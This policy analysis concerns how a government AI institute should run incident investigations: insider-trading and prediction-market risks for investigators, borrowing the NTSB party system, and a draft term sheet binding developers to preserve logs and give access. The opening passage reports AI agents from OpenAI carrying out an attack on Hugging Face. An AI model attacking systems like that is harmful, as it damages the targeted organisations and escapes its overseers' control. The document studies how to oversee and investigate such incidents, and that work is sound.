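After the attack on Hugging Face, the evidence and the control of the AI agents also lay with different companies. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models had done it, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If investigators had traced the attack to OpenAI before OpenAI did and had not told the company, they would have delayed the response of the company best placed to stop the agents.

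The institute should therefore give A what it needs for the repair, such as the prompts that trigger the fault, the affected version and the times of known attacks. It should withhold the names of witnesses, the measures ministers are considering and its theories about who was to blame. A will still learn something about the investigation from what it receives, but that does less harm than leaving the fault unrepaired.

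The institute should also withhold some of the prompts from the developer. In the hypothetical test of A's model, institute staff found 24 failures in 200 prompts. They could send A 12 of the failures and keep the other 12 to test the repair. If the repaired model handled all 12 that A had seen but still failed on 10 of the others, A would have blocked the examples it was sent without fixing the fault.

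The deputy head or a named substitute should be available day and night to approve urgent messages to A. If attackers are already using the fault, a second member of the institute's staff can check the message and send it at once, and the deputy head can review it afterwards.

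## Market-sensitive information held by investigators

If the secondee's brother followed her advice and didn't buy Developer A's shares, securities law would probably not apply, because nobody would have traded. But if her advice led him to sell shares he already owned, both could face charges, because she would have given him material non-public information, which is undisclosed information that a reasonable investor would consider important. An AI incident produces a lot of this information, some of it about companies other than A.

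### When news of an incident becomes material

US courts have no fixed percentage above which information counts as material. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that courts should weigh the probability of an uncertain event against the size of its effect. Suppose withdrawing A's model would cut A's share price by 20%. If ministers see a 10% chance of withdrawal, the expected fall is 2%. At a 50% chance it is 10%, and once they have decided to withdraw the model it is close to 20%. A single failed test on the first morning may not be material, but the team's knowledge will probably become material well before ministers decide. The institute should therefore treat everything about the incident as material from the first day.

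The withdrawal would also affect other companies.

| Company (invented) | Why the withdrawal matters | Effect on its shares |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | It loses sales | Fall 20% |
| Investor that owns 15% of A | Its stake loses value | Fall 1% or 2% |
| Cloud supplier that gets a tenth of its revenue from A | A rents fewer computers | Fall 3% |
| Chip maker | A may delay its next order | Fall less than 1%, or far more if other developers have the same fault |
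| Rival B | It may gain A's customers or face the same restrictions | Could move either way |
| Hospital software company that relies on A's model | Its main product stops working | Fall 40% |

The hospital software company's shares fall furthest, but the company is easy to forget because the news will be about A. Information about B can be material even if nobody knows which way B's shares will move, since a trader can buy options that pay off after a large move in either direction.

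Using confidential information about one company to trade in another's shares can be insider trading. Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned in 2016 that Pfizer was about to buy it. Within minutes he bought options in Incyte, a similar company, and he made about $107,000 when its shares rose on the news. A jury found him liable in 2024, and he appealed. The case relied partly on Medivation's own policy, which barred staff from using its confidential information to trade in other companies. The institute's confidentiality agreement should include a similar ban.

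### How the law reaches officials

The main US rule on insider trading is Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. It bans fraud in connection with buying or selling any security. It does not mention insider trading, so the courts had to decide when trading on secret information is fraud. In the simplest case, an executive who uses such information to trade her own company's shares deceives the shareholders, to whom she owes a duty.

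An official at the institute owes A's shareholders no such duty, but can still commit fraud by trading on what they learn there. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), which concerned a lawyer who had traded on a takeover planned by his firm's client, the Supreme Court adopted the misappropriation theory. Under this theory, a person commits fraud by secretly using confidential information to trade, in breach of a duty to whoever entrusted them with it, which for an official is the government.

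The U.S. *STOCK Act* (2012) confirmed that executive branch employees owe a duty of trust and confidence to the government and to US citizens over material non-public information from their work. The secondee or the alumna would owe this duty as soon as she became an employee. B's engineer probably would not, because contractors are not normally employees under the Act. But a promise to keep information confidential can create the same duty, so the engineer should sign a confidentiality agreement before receiving any such information.

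The STOCK Act also requires senior officials to report their trades within 30 days of learning of them, and no later than 45 days after the trade. According to CREW, one such report, dated 22 June, showed that OPM's director, Scott Kupor, had sold his Robinhood shares. Most surge experts would be too junior or leave too soon for this requirement to apply, so the institute should ask them to report their trades anyway. The Act also bars some senior officials from buying shares in a stock-market listing on terms unavailable to the public, which will matter if OpenAI lists in 2027.

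#### Private shares and automatic sales

Rule 10b-5 covers private companies too. If A were private and ran a share sale for its staff that week, the alumna could break the rule by selling $500,000 of shares to an investor who did not know about the withdrawal. A itself could not safely run the sale once the institute had told it about the fault. Its lawyers would have to postpone the sale or tell the buyers about the fault.

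An investigator who adopts a written trading plan in good faith, before she has any inside information, can usually let the planned sales go ahead. She cannot change the plan after the institute has briefed her, and the SEC's rules require a waiting period before the first trade under a new plan. A private decision to sell is not enough, even if she made it before the briefing.

The Office of Legal Counsel saw two safeguards against Tech Force recruits misusing their stock options. Recusal would stop them from influencing the share price, and insider-trading law would deter improper purchases. An expert who investigates her own employer is not recused, so only insider-trading law remains as a safeguard.

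### The leak from the Medicare agency

*United States v. Blaszczak* shows how hard it can be to punish a leak of government plans. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) sets the rates that two large US health programmes pay for treatment, so a cut can lower the share prices of companies that provide it. David Blaszczak had left CMS to become a consultant to hedge funds. Between 2009 and 2014, Christopher Worrall, a CMS employee, told him about planned changes. Blaszczak passed the information to partners at one fund, Deerfield, which made money by betting that the affected companies' shares would fall.

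Prosecutors charged Worrall, Blaszczak and two Deerfield partners under Rule 10b-5, and under other laws against fraud and the conversion, or wrongful taking, of government property. The jury acquitted all four of the 10b-5 charges but convicted each of them of other crimes.

Juries do not give reasons, but the Rule 10b-5 charges required prosecutors to show that the person who leaked the information got some personal benefit. In 2019 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld the convictions and ruled that the other fraud charges did not require this proof (Dechert, 2023).

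Those other charges were weak for a different reason, which was that they required the defendants to have taken property or a "thing of value". In 2020 the Supreme Court held in *Kelly v. United States* that New Jersey officials who closed lanes leading to a bridge to punish a local mayor had interfered with a regulatory decision and had not tried to take government property. In January 2021 the Court set aside the Blaszczak judgment and told the appeals court to reconsider the case. By then the Justice Department itself had concluded that the CMS information was not property.

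In *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), the Second Circuit held, with one of three judges dissenting, that confidential plans for Medicare payment rates were not government property under the federal fraud statutes. The majority reasoned that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) does not sell its plans, and that after a leak it could still adopt, change or delay the new rates. They sent the case back so that prosecutors could drop the property charges, and they also set aside the remaining conspiracy convictions.

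The judges also described a case closer to emergency planning. A jury had convicted a woman named Aytes of stealing documents from the agency that insures US bank deposits. The documents set out how the agency would close four banks in a severe financial crisis. The trial judge overturned the verdict, and in 2021 the government dropped its appeal because it could not meaningfully distinguish the case from Blaszczak's.

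A plan to make developer A withdraw its model resembles a plan to change Medicare rates, because ministers could still change their minds after a leak. Under the Second Circuit's reasoning, an official who leaked the plan would therefore probably not have taken property. Rule 10b-5 would still apply if someone traded on the leak, but prosecutors would need evidence of a personal benefit to the official.

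A's own secrets, by contrast, may be property. In *United States v. Chastain* (2025), the same court held that confidential business information can be property if it has commercial value to the company that owns it, according to Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026). A's unpublished training methods would probably meet that test.

### Betting on the outcome

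An official can also profit without trading shares. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people buy contracts that pay out if a specified event happens, such as a company withdrawing a product by Friday. These markets can offer contracts on private developers as easily as on publicly traded ones.

The first US prosecution for insider trading on a prediction market began in April 2026. Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a Special Forces soldier, allegedly helped plan the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Prosecutors say he bet about $33,000 on Polymarket beforehand and made about $410,000. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial was due to begin on 7 December, according to Infobae's *La defensa del exmilitar acusado de apostar con información sobre la detención* (2026).

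Two of the charges rely on the "Eddie Murphy rule", a part of the Commodity Exchange Act nicknamed after a film about a stolen crop report. Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026) notes that nobody had faced charges under it before. One part of the rule covers federal employees and agents, and another covers anyone who misappropriates government information and trades on it, which would include B's engineer. Neither part requires the information to be property, so the argument that succeeded in Blaszczak's case would not help a defendant.

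On 26 October Judge Margaret Garnett refused to dismiss the case. She held that the plan for the raid could be property for a separate wire-fraud charge, because most of its value to the government came from its being secret. By that reasoning, a secret plan to trap people using A's model for attacks might be property even if the decision to withdraw the model was not.

She left open whether Van Dyke's bets were "swaps", a kind of financial contract that the Act covers. Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026) reports the government's argument that investors in Venezuelan debt could have used the same bets to protect against losses. That argument would be easier to make about A's model, because the hospital software company would have an obvious reason to insure against a withdrawal.

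Prosecutors expect Van Dyke to argue that soldiers did not widely regard such betting as illegal or improper, according to The Straits Times' *Soldier claims military bets on secrets is common, US says*. The institute can prevent a similar misunderstanding by telling every expert in writing that the trading ban covers bets.

Later cases have involved people in private companies. In May 2026 prosecutors charged an engineer at an internet search company who had allegedly looked up its unpublished list of the year's top searches. He risked about $2.7 million on bets about the list and made about $1.2 million, according to National Law Review's *Keeping Tabs*. Auditors, whose position is closer to an investigator's, may also have been tempted to bet on confidential information. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) covered one such case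 in September.

The prediction market Kalshi bars anyone with direct or indirect influence over an event from betting on it. In April it penalised two election candidates who had each bet less than $100 on their own races, according to Mondaq's *CFTC And Kalshi Announce Enforcement Actions Targeting Prediction Markets*. The US Senate banned its members and staff from prediction markets the same month.

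| US rule | What it covers | Main difficulty if an official misuses the withdrawal plan |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 | Trading in shares and other securities, and tips that lead to trades | For a tip, proving a personal benefit |
| Wire fraud and conversion | Taking property or a thing of value | The plan is probably not property |
| Eddie Murphy rule | Trading in swaps and some other contracts | Proving that a bet is a swap |
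| Ethics regulation, 5 CFR 2635.703 | Any improper use of the information for private gain | Breaking it is not in itself a crime |

### The British rules

Britain's main criminal law on insider dealing is the Criminal Justice Act 1993. People who get inside information through their jobs may not trade on it, disclose it improperly or encourage someone else to trade. The maximum sentence is ten years. Prosecutors need not show that the leaker gained anything, so a tip to a friend is easier to prosecute than in the United States. But the Act mainly covers publicly traded securities, which leaves out most private share sales.

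Bets fall under gambling law. In 2025 the Gambling Commission charged 15 people over bets on the date of the 2024 general election.

### What an official could gain between Monday and Thursday

In the invented case, a press officer at the US institute learns on Monday that A will withdraw its model on Thursday. He isn't working on the investigation, so section 208, which bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, may not have required him to sell his 200 shares in A. The shares are worth $250 each, or $50,000 in total. On Thursday the price falls 20% to $200.

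| What he does on Monday (invented) | Calculation | Gain or loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Sells his shares in A | 20% of $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Sells $50,000 of shares in A's cloud supplier | 3% of $50,000 | $1,500 |
| Tells a friend, who sells $200,000 of shares in A | 20% of $200,000 | $40,000, all for the friend |
| Pays 10 cents each for 50,000 bets that A will withdraw the model, which each pay $1 | $50,000 minus the $5,000 cost | $45,000 |

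If he sells his own shares, a court can make him give up the $10,000 he saved and pay a civil penalty of up to three times that amount, for a total of up to $40,000. He could also go to prison. His only safe choice is to keep the shares and accept the loss.

The sale of the supplier's shares is a less clear case. His lawyer could argue that a 3% fall was too small or too hard to predict for the information to be material. Prosecutors could answer that A provides a tenth of the supplier's revenue and that he sold on the day he heard the news.

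The press officer makes no money from the tip to his friend, but the Supreme Court held in *Salman v. United States* (2016) that giving inside information to a relative or friend who trades on it can count as a personal benefit. He might have to pay a civil penalty of three times the loss his friend avoided, or $120,000.

The bet pays much more than selling his own shares and needs a tenth as much money, so a ban that covers only shares would miss the most tempting trade.

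### Trading controls

People working on an incident have traded on it before. In 2017 the credit bureau Equifax discovered a huge theft of personal data and told some staff preparing its response that they were working for an unnamed client. One of them, Sudhakar Reddy Bonthu, worked out that the client was Equifax. He spent about $2,000 on options that would gain value if its shares fell, and made more than $75,000. He later pleaded guilty to insider trading. Giving an incident a code name would therefore not be enough to prevent investigators from trading on it.

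The institute should start by listing everyone who knows about the incident, what they know and when they learned it. The list should include press officers, IT administrators and ministers' staff, and A should keep its own list. If A's shares fall sharply on Wednesday, financial regulators can compare both lists with the trading records.

The institute also needs a list of restricted securities. A list naming only A and the hospital software company would itself be a valuable tip. The institute should therefore always keep a long list, covering every publicly traded developer and its main investors, suppliers and customers, so that nobody can learn much from it during an incident. For private developers, the list should cover share sales and any funds set up to hold their shares.

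Other institute staff should ask an ethics official for permission before they trade anything on the list. The official should answer yes or no without giving reasons, and permission should expire after two days. Permission does not make a trade legal if the employee has inside information that the official doesn't know about.

A complete ban on trading is simpler for the incident team, because refusing permission for a trade could reveal that a particular company was under suspicion. The ban should cover shares, options and bets, including trades by partners, children who live at home and anyone else whose money the expert manages. The institute usually can't give orders to an expert's husband, but it can make his agreement a condition of her joining. She should tell him only that the ban comes with the job.

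An expert who has to sell her shares must do so before the institute briefs her. The trading ban should then last until one full trading day after the announcement, or longer if she still knows something that is not public. In the invented tests, company B's model failed almost as often as company A's, so the team could not trade B's shares until the institute published that result, even after A's withdrawal became public.

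### Share bans at other regulators

Some regulators avoid much of this work by restricting what their staff may own. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes a list of companies, including reactor operators and their suppliers. Commissioners, senior officials, staff in certain other jobs, and their spouses and minor children may not own securities in those companies. The Food and Drug Administration has a similar ban for many employees but exempts special government employees, which many surge experts would be. SEC staff may own shares in many companies, but they need permission before most trades and usually have to hold what they buy for at least six months.

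An AI institute could copy the nuclear commission's ban on owning shares for its permanent staff and the experts it keeps on retainer. On the first day of an incident, nobody would need to check whether they owned shares in A. The ban would also remove the conflict of interest, whereas under a trading ban an expert could still have $50,000 at stake in her own findings. The ownership ban should exempt diversified funds, since almost every large fund owns shares in Amazon or Microsoft.

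The ban on owning shares would suit surge experts less well. An engineer whose shares are locked up cannot sell them in time, and many engineers have most of their savings in one developer. For them, a ban on trading and a narrower role are more realistic.

### Whether to wait until the markets close

The US government's June 2026 order restricting Anthropic's models arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, after the stock markets had closed. There is no evidence that officials chose the time for that reason. Anthropic was still private, but its investor Amazon was publicly traded. Officials and several companies had known about the problem before the order, and any of them could have traded Amazon's shares that day.

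The usual reason for waiting until the market closes is fairness. If the institute announces A's withdrawal at 11 a.m., automated traders will react within seconds, while a nurse with A's shares in her pension may not hear about it until that evening. An announcement after 4 p.m. in New York gives everyone more time to read it. Waiting also gives the institute a few more hours to correct an early diagnosis, which may be wrong, before investors sell in a panic and cannot undo their trades.

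Governments have sometimes kept much larger secrets to protect markets. In the autumn of 2008 the Bank of England lent about £62 billion to two failing banks, RBS and HBOS, and kept the loans secret for a year. If depositors had known, they might have withdrawn their money and caused the banks to collapse. But Lloyds shareholders voted to buy HBOS without knowing about the loans. In 2019 a High Court judge found that Lloyds should have told them, but he rejected their claim for damages.

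That argument is much weaker for a dangerous AI model. A bank run can destroy a bank that might have survived, but customers who stop using A's model are safer. Delay also gives more people time to learn the secret and trade on it. Equifax waited about six weeks to announce the theft of its data, and Bonthu traded during that time. Waiting for the stock market to close would not stop people from trading on leaks in event-betting markets, which stay open all night.

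The institute can often warn people immediately and still limit disorder in the market. US exchanges can halt trading in a company's shares while important news comes out, and companies on the Nasdaq must normally tell the exchange at least ten minutes before they release such news during trading hours. The institute should have contact details for the exchange and the SEC ready before an incident, and should tell A when the announcement will come so that A can notify the exchange.

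If A's model is helping attackers break into hospital networks at 11 a.m., the institute should warn the public at once, even if the exchange has not yet halted trading. It should not warn a few hospitals privately and the rest that evening, because the others would stay exposed and staff at the first few would have the same market-sensitive information as the press officer. If the fault is serious but nobody faces harm in the next few hours, the institute can wait until 4 p.m. It should not wait until Thursday to protect the markets, but it could do so for a safety reason, such as giving hospitals time to replace software their patients depend on.

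## Terms to agree with developers before an incident

The institute needs Developer A's logs, engineers and computers from the first hour, and A's lawyers may want to negotiate over each of them. Agreeing terms takes time even when the company is willing. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, but it did not agree terms with METR until eight days later. A government can avoid a delay like this by settling the terms before an incident.

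Air-accident investigators have used the party system for decades. Under this system, the manufacturer supplies technical staff to an investigation but does not decide its findings. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) applies the same standing rules to every accident, so nobody has to negotiate terms after a crash.

### How the party system works

The NTSB has about 400 employees. It investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus about 500 accidents in other kinds of transport, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. It could not employ a specialist on every aircraft, so it borrows specialists from companies under rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022).

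1. The investigator-in-charge chooses the parties. A party must be an organisation whose staff, activities or products played a part in the accident, and it must have qualified technical people to lend. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, has a right to take part.
2. Some people may not represent a party. The rules bar lawyers and anyone who also represents insurers or people claiming compensation. Where practicable, they also keep out anyone who had direct involvement in the accident.
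3. Each representative signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*. She acknowledges that she may not withhold relevant information, and certifies that she is not there to prepare for a lawsuit.
4. NTSB staff supervise the work. Company specialists join groups that each document one aspect of the accident under an NTSB investigator. Everyone in a group signs its notes, and a member who still disagrees writes the objection into them.
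5. The NTSB controls what becomes public. Parties must promptly hand over what they find and may not release it themselves. A company can tell its own staff what they need to know to fix a safety problem, but must inform the investigator before it makes the fix.
6. The NTSB alone determines the probable cause. Parties can submit their own proposed findings, but they take no part in the analysis.

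Each company also appoints a coordinator with enough authority to answer requests quickly, without asking senior managers each time.

In the invented case, these rules would probably keep the secondee off the investigation team, because she helped plan the suspect training run. A would have to send a colleague in her place, and investigators would interview the secondee as a witness. She could bring one representative of her choice, even a lawyer, but that person could not argue for A's interests. The alumna would probably be a witness too, since the NTSB almost never lets outside consultants join its groups.

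The NTSB also leaves the emergency response to others. On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing 737 Max 9 in flight. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day, and the NTSB determined the probable cause more than 17 months later.

### Criticism of the party system

One objection to this arrangement is that the companies with the most to lose help to investigate themselves. Salon (1999) reported that this concern had led the NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, to commission a study from RAND, a research organisation. The resulting report, *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), found that the arrangement worked well in most circumstances, despite "inherent conflicts of interest" that could damage an investigation or appear to do so.

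RAND thought the problem had grown because companies could lose more in court after a major crash. It strongly recommended that the NTSB make more use of experts from universities and government laboratories. Seven years later, the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* found that these experts still had mostly supporting roles.

The same report describes lobbying after American Airlines flight 587 crashed in New York in 2001, killing 265 people. Ellen Engleman Conners, who chaired the NTSB, said the airline and the manufacturer, Airbus, both put intense pressure on board members. She said lobbying had delayed investigations but had not changed a result. In a split vote, the board then reordered the causes its staff had recommended, giving more weight to the rudder's design and less to the airline's pilot training. The new order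 matched the board's latest safety recommendations, which could explain the change, but outsiders could not rule out that lobbying had influenced it.

Victims have no equivalent influence. They cannot take part in an investigation or ask a court to review its findings, as Green and Pounian point out in *DC Circuit Court Rules NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial*. Both lawyers have an interest in the argument because their firm represents crash victims, but the imbalance is real.

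The problem could be worse in an AI incident. The airline and Airbus wanted different conclusions, so each had a reason to expose weaknesses in the other's case. If A is the only party, no other participant will have both technical knowledge and a reason to contradict it. The institute should therefore also invite A's cloud supplier, the hospital software company that relies on A's model, and a hospital where the model failed.

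### How the NTSB punished Boeing

Boeing signed the party agreement two days after the door-plug accident. On 25 June 2024, one of its senior vice presidents gave journalists unpublished information about the investigation, which was still under way, and speculated about the accident's cause. Some of what she said was inaccurate or new to the investigators. NTSB's *Letter to The Boeing Company* (2024) followed two days later.

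The NTSB had already warned Boeing in March. It now considered removing the company as a party but kept it, with restrictions. Boeing lost access to the information the NTSB was producing and could not question witnesses at a hearing in August. The NTSB also announced that it would subpoena company witnesses, and it notified the Justice Department. Boeing said it deeply regretted some of the comments, according to Swezey's *NTSB Sanctions Boeing for Disclosing Confidential Information*.

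After this punishment, Boeing still had to give the NTSB information, but the NTSB no longer had to share its own. An AI institute would need legal powers to do the same to A, because A could otherwise stop answering.

The investigators also needed evidence that no sanction could produce. In March 2024, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that investigators still did not know who had worked on the door plug. Boeing had found no record of the work, which was done the previous September. Its security cameras had recorded over the footage, which the company normally kept for only 30 days, so the footage was gone before the accident.

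### What transfers to AI

An AI institute would need only a signed agreement to copy most of the party system's working rules. It could choose which of A's engineers take part, exclude those who built the failing system, put its own staff in charge of each group and keep A out of the analysis.

An agreement with developers could not copy the powers of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The Code of Federal Regulations lets NTSB investigators enter an accident site, copy or seize records, and issue subpoenas that a federal court can enforce. The NTSB alone decides how and when to test the evidence. After an accident, the aircraft's operator must preserve the wreckage and records until the NTSB takes custody of them. These powers matter more than the NTSB's fines, which in 2022 could not exceed $1,850 for several kinds of violation.

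The NTSB also has a permanent staff who can recognise a misleading answer. CAISSI has only a few dozen people, so it might supervise A's engineers without being able to challenge them. And A's model stays on A's computers, where the company could alter it during the investigation, whereas a wrecked aircraft is much harder to change without anyone noticing.

### What binds developers now

Developers have made many promises to cooperate with governments, but few of them would compel A to help in an investigation.

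| Law or agreement | What it requires or promises | Does it compel help in an investigation? |
|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements | Access to models before and after release | No |
| UK testing agreements | Testing and joint research | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Information and access to the model on request | Yes, but neither article makes a developer lend engineers |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Reports of serious incidents | Only the report |
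| California law | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Only the report |
| New York law, from 1 January 2027 | A report within 72 hours | Only the report |
| Illinois whistleblower protections, from 1 January 2027 | Protection for staff who report concerns | No |
| Pledges on embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators working inside the company | No |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | No |

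#### Testing agreements

In May 2026 CAISI, as the US institute was then called, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. The agreements cover testing before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers often supply models with reduced safeguards for testing. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already renegotiated their 2024 agreements.

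This access would help the institute measure how often A's model fails. But the announcement did not mention preserving logs, interviewing engineers or responding to an emergency. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the web page describing the agreements and did not explain why, Transformer reported. The framework for testing models' hacking skills that the White House finalised in August is also voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

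Britain's AISI also relies on agreements. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Microsoft announced one in May. The government's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI promised more sharing of technical information with AISI but was not legally binding. In September 2026 the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister which incidents developers had to report and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

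#### The EU's powers

The European Commission can demand documents and other information from a developer under Article 91 of the AI Act. Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate a model if that information is insufficient or if the office is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

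These are the strongest powers in the table, but they may be slow. The AI Office must consult a board of member states before it evaluates a model, and it must give the developer time to reply to each request. The Office would get A's training records under Article 91, but someone would still have to explain what is missing from them.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives its signatories deadlines for a first report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

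#### State laws and promises

California's incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which can pass them to the federal government. A report needs little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. New York's law sets a shorter deadline but also requires only a report. The Illinois protections may encourage an engineer to come forward, but they do not require her employer to answer questions.

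On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. Evaluators who already have accounts and know a developer's systems could be very useful on the first day of an incident, but neither pledge obliges the evaluators to work for the government.

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. An external auditor might find that a developer keeps poor records, and that finding would be more useful before an incident than during one.

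#### Proposals in Congress

The United States still has no AI equivalent of the NTSB. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would write the US institute's role into law and raise its budget. According to Transformer, the bill would mostly let the institute continue its present work, although it also calls for a study of whether the institute needs more authority. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would require frontier developers to hire licensed auditors but not to follow the auditors' advice. Neither proposal would give investigators access to A's engineers within hours of an incident.

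### A draft term sheet

Until the law changes, a government can get these commitments only if developers agree to them. The draft terms borrow from the party system and are meant to fix problems METR encountered at OpenAI.

| Clause | What Developer A agrees to (invented) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preservation of logs | Keep internal logs, training records and saved versions of its models for 12 months, and stop all deletion within an hour of a request | A request made after the failure cannot recover what A has already deleted |
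| 2. Named engineers | Keep a list of one coordinator, four engineers and their deputies, and have one of them answer within two hours, day or night | Investigators need someone who can explain the logs without waiting for managers' approval |
| 3. Access to the model and records | Within 12 hours, provide the failing version, earlier versions, a version without outer safeguards and complete logs, including for internal models | METR could not query the internal model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, and at first received incomplete transcripts |
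| 4. Protection of staff who speak | Release current and former staff from promises of silence for the investigation, and never punish them or cancel their equity for answering | An engineer with $1,000,000 in unvested RSUs has a strong reason to say little |
| 5. No veto over findings | Have 24 hours to point out errors and trade secrets, after which the institute decides what to publish | A can correct mistakes but cannot delay or soften the conclusion |
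| 6. Costs | Pay its own staff and provide computing up to a fixed limit, while the institute pays for everything else | Help that A already owes is less of a favour than help it offers during the crisis |
| 7. Confidentiality | Mark its secrets, while the institute uses them only for the incident and lists every office that may see them | A will share more if it knows where the information will go |
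| 8. Consequences of refusal | Accept that the institute will publish any refusal the same day and that the government may suspend its contracts with A | Otherwise A could break its promise at no cost |

CAISSI's officials now also report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which makes Clause 7 harder to write in the United States. If that office will receive A's records, the agreement should name it, because A may otherwise withhold information from the institute.

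Clause 1 should not become a reason to store every customer's conversations for a year. A can keep records of training, changes and system activity for the full year but delete most conversations on its usual schedule. Once an incident begins, A should preserve any conversations that might be evidence.

Clause 5 gives A less time than the party system would. The NTSB normally gives a company at least ten days' notice before it publishes information the company has marked as secret, but it can publish a trade secret if it needs the secret to support a key finding. Ten days would be too long if hospitals were under attack. The institute could publish the warning immediately and use the 24-hour review for the technical report.

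The last clause is the weakest. If A were worth $100 billion, a 20% fall in its share price would cost its shareholders $20 billion, so the threat of losing a $200 million government contract would not stop A from hiding the fault if it wanted to. Publishing A's refusal would hurt it more, because customers and investors would wonder what it was hiding.

A is more likely to sign if the government makes promises too. The agreement could prevent another dispute like the one over Fable 5 by entitling A to written evidence of the fault, the prompts that trigger it and access to an official who can answer questions at any hour. It should also define "incident", so that the institute cannot use the emergency terms to ask about A's training methods out of general curiosity.

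The government should offer every frontier developer the same terms and publish them without the engineers' names. Wherever it can, it should include the terms in its contracts to buy AI services so that courts can enforce them. It should also test the terms. Once a year, the institute could ask each developer on a Sunday night for the logs from one randomly chosen hour, which would reveal any delays before a real incident.

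### Voluntary terms or legal powers?

The best argument for voluntary terms is that compulsion makes people less candid. An engineer under subpoena will probably bring a lawyer and answer only what the investigator asks. A company that expects a fine may have its lawyers talk to investigators before its engineers do.

The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. It can also keep some voluntarily submitted safety information confidential if publishing it would discourage people from sending more. These protections are meant to encourage candour, but they operate alongside the NTSB's power to issue subpoenas, so candour does not require a purely voluntary system.

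Denmark's experience supports this. In 2001 it passed a law that required air traffic controllers to report safety incidents but promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment. The air traffic service received about 980 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before. Controllers apparently minded a legal duty to report less than the risk of punishment and publicity. The evidence comes from one small profession, and many of the extra reports may have concerned minor events, so it does not prove that AI engineers would respond the same way.

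Candour also matters much less for records, because a log contains the same entries whether A hands it over willingly or under a court order, provided A has not deleted or altered it. A legal duty to preserve records and provide access to the model would therefore have little downside.

A more serious weakness of voluntary terms is that A can withdraw from them when it has the most to hide. They also leave the institute dependent on A's goodwill, as METR was on OpenAI's. The institute would have less reason to be lenient with A if it could obtain a court order.

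Legal powers would not solve everything. Parliament or Congress could take years to grant them, and a developer could challenge an order in court while the model kept failing. A government might also struggle to enforce an order against a company whose staff and computers are abroad. Even the NTSB relies on companies' cooperation for most of its technical help, and it kept Boeing as a party to an investigation after two warnings.

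The law should therefore require what investigators can check: that developers preserve records, give access to the model and make engineers available for questions. It should punish destroying evidence or lying, and prevent honest answers from being used against the engineers who give them. The term sheet can cover practical details, such as telephone numbers and computing limits, which change too often for a statute.

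Under either arrangement, the institute would have less need to borrow anyone from A, because the secondee could answer its questions that morning without leaving the company.
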